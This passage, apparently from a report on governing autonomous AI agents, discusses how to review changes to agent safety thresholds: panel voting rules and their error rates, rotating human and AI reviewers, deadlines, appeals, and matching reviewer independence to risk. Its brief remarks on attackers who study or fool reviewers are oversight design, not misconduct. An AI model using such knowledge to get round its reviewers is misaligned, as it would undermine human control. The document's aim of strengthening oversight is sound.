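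A panel can approve fewer bad changes and refuse fewer good ones than a single reviewer, depending on its voting rule. Suppose each reviewer wrongly approves 10% of bad changes and wrongly refuses 20% of good ones, independently of the others. If three reviewers must all approve a change, only 0.1% of bad changes pass, but the panel refuses 49% of good ones. If two approvals are enough, 2.8% of bad changes pass and the panel refuses 10% of good ones.

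Shared mistakes shrink these gains, so the members should have different employers. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers record their assessments before they see anyone else's. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), AI agents received reviews of their data analyses from other AI agents. After the reviews, 42% of the agents changed how they measured the outcome, but their results were no closer together afterward. The paper also warns that agents who see one another's conclusions may end up copying the same agents. The researchers in Baig and colleagues' study benefited from talking, but they had first scored the proposals alone. A panel could likewise vote, discuss the case, vote again and publish both votes.

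Rotating reviewers limits capture, but the panel loses experience. If a company replaces one of three panel members each year, two members always know its history and nobody stays longer than three years. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) recommends rotating AI models as well, because a system in which the same model always proposes and the same model always criticises may develop predictable blind spots. Rotating models would hinder an attacker who had studied one reviewer, but not one who had found a trick that works on all of them.

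A deadline protects the overseen party from a reviewer who never answers. If the deadline passes, a request to loosen a threshold should fail, since otherwise a department could get thresholds loosened by sending more requests than anyone can read. But then a reviewer can refuse a change by doing nothing, so overdue requests should go to a substitute reviewer. After a change of model, the safe default is the stricter starting threshold, as in the payments procedure, rather than the last approved one.

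Appeals correct mistaken refusals, but they let more bad changes through if only the overseen party can appeal. With the same error rates as before, a second reviewer who reconsidered every refusal would cut wrongful refusals from 20% to 4% but raise the share of bad changes that pass from 10% to 19%. An appeal should therefore require new evidence or a procedural mistake. Someone who represents the people at risk should also be able to appeal approvals.

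Tightening a threshold should need no approval, but if going back to the old threshold counted as loosening and required a full review, managers would hesitate to tighten on suspicion alone. A temporary tightening could instead revert to the last approved value after 30 days unless the reviewer extends it. The company also has to limit how often it tightens thresholds, because a fraudster could send a burst of odd invoices to provoke a tightening, then slip in a forged one while the clerk works through hundreds of harmless payments.

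### Matching the reviewer to the threshold

Banks may soon be able to make reviews more independent as the risk rises. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a bank write a profile of each agent, covering how much it does alone, where it works, which actions it may take and what controls contain it. At the lowest level of assurance, the bank compiles the profile from its own records. At the next, it tests the agent in its own environment, and at the highest, a qualified independent assessor runs the same tests. A profile expires after a set period, or earlier if the model, tools, credentials or controls change materially. The proposal is a working draft with no results yet.

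For routine limits, such as those on an agent that files meeting notes, the lower levels of review are enough. The manager can propose a change, a different model can check the figures in a new conversation, and a person can review a random sample of these decisions every few months. If a badly set threshold would cost $300 a year, an auditor who costs $100 an hour should spend no more than three hours reviewing it. A fixed ceiling limits the damage if the manager and the model make the same mistake.

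Changes to limits on agents that move large sums, delete data or change production systems need review by a person outside the department who can reject them. AI reviewers can search the evidence for errors first, ideally with two models that the company has found to make different mistakes. An internal auditor is a good choice when the company would bear the loss. If most of the harm would fall on customers, the company should use an outside assessor that it does not select and cannot replace, even though this takes weeks longer.

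Changes to company-wide safety frameworks need several reviewers, because the potential harm extends far beyond the company and no single candidate has the knowledge, independence and power to refuse a change. A non-profit evaluator with inside access could test the model and report whether a new wording would loosen the threshold. A trust whose members own no shares could then decide whether to allow the change. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could do this if it had a veto over amendments to the company's policy. A government body would still need the power to step in, since a company that grants a veto by contract may later find a way to take it back.

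Review on this scale would probably take weeks, and the delay would affect the developer most if it wanted to reword a threshold while testing a model that might cross it.
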